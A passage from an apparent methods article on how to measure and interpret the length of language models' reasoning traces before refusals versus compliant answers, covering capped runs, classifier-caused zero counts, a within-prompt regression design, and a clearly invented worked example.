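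Giving unfinished traces a default label creates its own error. Yamaguchi and colleagues left them out of their main analysis, but in a later test that interfered with the model's internal activity to make it comply, they scored them as 0, the same as a refusal. That was a sensible precaution against exaggerating how much the interference raised compliance. In a study of length, though, it would count the longest traces as refusals, so the model would seem to reason longest before refusing.

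### Summarised and combined counts

According to Anthropic, the reasoning summaries from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are more verbose in their first few lines than afterwards. This might give readers the false impression that these models do most of their reasoning at the start.

The counts that providers report can also mislead. OpenAI's pro mode adds together all the work a model does to produce an answer, so a large count may not come from a single long trace. OpenAI also lets developers change the effort setting mid-conversation, but the response record still shows the original setting. A researcher who relied on that record could mistake a change in effort for a change in how difficult the requests were for the model. Researchers can prevent this by logging every setting themselves or by starting a new conversation for each run.

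### Models that skip the trace

Some models decide whether to write a trace. Anthropic says that Claude skips it for simple tasks at low effort, may skip it for simple queries at medium effort, and almost always writes one at high effort. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message also suppresses the trace, and asking the model to think hard encourages one. If harmful prompts in a test tend to contain phrases such as "just tell me," those phrases could shorten the traces even if the harmfulness of the prompts had no effect.

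A count of zero may also come from something other than the model. A sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a refusal with no output tokens, where a separate safety classifier had declined the request. Anthropic lists six current models with such classifiers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, a classifier can also stop a response partway through, so the count depends on when the classifier acted. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted a response that contained a short reasoning text but reported zero reasoning tokens.

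| Reason for the zero | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| The model skipped the trace | No reasoning block, and the response ended normally |
| A classifier refused | The response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping |
| A conflict in the settings turned reasoning off | No reasoning block, even on hard requests |
| The service reported the count wrongly | The response contains reasoning text |

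Treating all of these zeros as instant decisions makes a model look more reflexive than it is. If a classifier blocked 40 more prompts in the opening example, and the researcher recorded them as refusals with no reasoning tokens, the average for refusals would fall from 258 to 195. Leaving the zeros out can also mislead, and is easy to do by accident. Many researchers take logarithms of trace lengths, and because zero has no logarithm, their software may silently drop every run that has no trace.

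### The design

A study that handles these problems starts by running an open-weight model many times on every prompt, with the same settings throughout. Comparing refusals with compliant answers to the same prompt rules out the prompt's length, topic and difficulty as explanations for a difference in trace length. Each prompt needs many runs because it contributes to the comparison only if it produces both outcomes. If a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, five runs have only a 41% chance of including both outcomes, while 20 runs have an 88% chance.

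The analysis then separates differences within prompts from differences between them. For run j on prompt i, let L be the trace length, let R be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a compliant answer, and let R̄ be the prompt's refusal rate. The researcher fits

$$\log L_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_W\,(R_{ij} - \bar R_i) + \beta_B\,\bar R_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where β_W is the difference between refusals and compliant answers to the same prompt, and β_B measures whether prompts that the model refuses more often get longer traces. The two can have opposite signs. When Wang made the same split for people solving grid puzzles, with right answers in place of refusals, the slope was +0.24 within puzzles and −0.54 between them.

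The researcher should set the difficulty of the prompts before running the model. For the bicycle-lock request, one version could say that the user has lost the key to their own lock, another could give no reason, and a third could say that the lock belongs to a neighbour. People who haven't seen the model's answers then rate how clear each version is and, separately, how much harm an answer could do. If traces are longest for the version without a reason, ambiguity is probably lengthening them. If they lengthen steadily as the possible harm increases, the model may be responding to severity instead.

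Labellers then divide each trace into passages that weigh the request, recite a policy or draft an answer, and the analysis counts each type separately. The labels need checking against length, because a longer trace is more likely to contain any given type of passage. *BiasTrace* (2026) does this for a label called overthinking. Traces with the label averaged 885 tokens and traces without it 378. After the researchers controlled for length, traces with the label still had about 2.5 times the odds of a biased answer (p = 0.018), so the label provided information that the token count did not.

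The study keeps capped runs in the data as a third outcome. If 12 of 20 runs refuse, 5 comply and 3 reach the cap, the refusal rate would have been between 60% and 75% had every run finished, and the study should report that range. Median lengths are safer than averages because the median doesn't depend on how long the capped runs would have been, as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the cap. Capped runs can also be informative. *ARBOR* (2026) finds that they used about twice as many tokens on dead ends as finished runs on the same question (5,065 against 2,588 on a set of logic puzzles).

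Prefix resampling can locate the point in a trace where the model settles on a decision. The researcher applies it to short and long traces for the same prompt and records the token after which nearly all continuations end the same way.

Finally, the researcher writes down what each explanation predicts before looking at the results:

| Explanation | Weighing, for the same prompt | When the outcome settles |
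|---|---|---|
| Length reflects only the prompt's difficulty | About equal for both outcomes | No later in longer traces for the same prompt |
| The model decides early and then writes up its choice | Little before the outcome settles | Early, however long the trace |
| The model weighs the request until something tips it | May differ between outcomes | Later in longer traces |

Almost any pattern of trace lengths can seem to fit a favoured explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) points out that output length alone can't distinguish a model that runs the same process for longer from one whose process has changed. The paper compares the paths that models' internal activity follows as they write. On programming problems, these paths became less direct in every model as the problems got harder, and reasoning models differed from ordinary ones only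 after an adjustment for length.

The plan should also specify what happens if too many runs reach the cap. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) had a rule that 90% of traces should finish, but none of its settings met it. Traces from one training method also reached the cap more often than traces from the other (41.9% against 35.5% in one test). As its plan required, the paper reported that comparison as descriptive only.

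### The design on invented data

Suppose a researcher runs one model 20 times on each of 40 plainly harmful prompts and 40 borderline prompts, with a cap of 1,000 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, every prompt in a group gives the same results:

| Prompt and outcome | Runs | Weighing | Policy recital | Drafting | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, refuses | 19 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 150 |
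| Plainly harmful, complies | 1 | 60 | 0 | 240 | 300 |
| Borderline, refuses | 6 | 200 | 150 | 0 | 350 |
| Borderline, complies | 11 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Borderline, reaches the cap | 3 | ? | ? | ? | over 1,000 |

The researcher later lets the capped runs continue. Of the three on each borderline prompt, two end in refusal and one in compliance, all after 900 tokens of weighing. The average lengths at each stage of the analysis are:

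| Comparison | Refusals | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| All finished runs, pooled | 198 | 575 |
| Finished runs, plainly harmful prompts | 150 | 300 |
| Finished runs, borderline prompts | 350 | 600 |
| Weighing only, plainly harmful prompts | 60 | 60 |
| Weighing only, borderline prompts, finished runs | 200 | 200 |
| Weighing only, borderline prompts, all runs | 375 | 258 |

In the pooled comparison, this model appears to reason almost three times as long before complying as before refusing. The gap shrinks when we compare runs on the same type of prompt. The rest of it comes entirely from drafts being longer than recited policies, so it disappears when we count only the text in which the model weighs whether to comply.

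When the capped runs are included again, the difference reappears in the opposite direction, with refusals of borderline prompts following more weighing than compliant answers do. This result depends on the capped runs, which are three in every 20 and which many researchers would have discarded. The refusal rate on borderline prompts also rises, from 35% of finished runs to 40% of all runs.

Suppose resampling then shows that at least 19 of 20 continuations agree by token 100 in the ordinary borderline traces, for both the 350-token refusals and the 600-token compliant answers. The difference in their length would not reflect a difference in when the outcome settled. Suppose also that in the traces that reached the cap, the continuations stay divided until about token 800.

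The results still support the claim that borderline requests get more weighing than plainly harmful ones, but not the claim that refusing takes less reasoning. The ordinary traces fit a model that decides early and then writes up its decision, while the capped traces fit a model that weighs the request until something settles the decision. The researcher still doesn't know whether a good argument or an unlucky choice of words settled it at token 800.

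### What someone with only the counts can do

An outsider who sees token counts but no traces can still use part of this design. They can run each prompt many times, compare token counts between different outcomes of the same prompt, log the settings and stop reasons, and report which runs hit the token limit. They can't separate the tokens spent weighing the decision from those spent drafting the response, or tell when the model made the decision, so even a reliable difference within prompts would have several possible explanations.

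The counts are more useful for choosing which cases to review. *U-Space* found that wrong answers had longer traces on all four of its tests, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times those of right answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that length was informative about groups of answers but not enough to judge a single one. Suppose a service makes 10,000 safety decisions, 100 of them wrong, and 30 of the wrong ones are among the 500 with the longest traces. A reviewer who read those 500 would find 30 mistakes, compared with about five in 500 chosen at random. The other 94% of the long-trace decisions would be correct, so the reviewer would still have to read each case to tell whether the decision was wrong.

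Reviewers should also read some of the shortest traces, because a model that leans towards complying may make its worst mistakes quickly. They should read a random sample of the rest to see how many mistakes the flag misses.

A length threshold for flagging has to come from requests similar to those it will be used on. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length to separate right from wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 in eight models. On a different kind of test, the AUROC fell in every model, by 0.079 to 0.220, and length transferred worst of the signals measured. Length worked as well in models without reasoning training as in reasoning models, so it can help find mistakes without showing anything about deliberation.

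A plain length limit is also hard to beat for filtering out bad traces in competition mathematics. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared one with more elaborate filters, and a limit of 10,000 to 12,000 words already did well. Much stricter limits quickly did harm because they also removed productive long traces, which could not be identified by length.

An outsider can also use counts to detect that a provider has changed something, by rerunning the same 50 prompts every week with the same settings. If every count rises by about 30%, a new tokenizer is a likely cause. If only the refusals get shorter, the provider may have changed the safety training or put a classifier in front of the model, and the recorded reasons for stopping should help show which.
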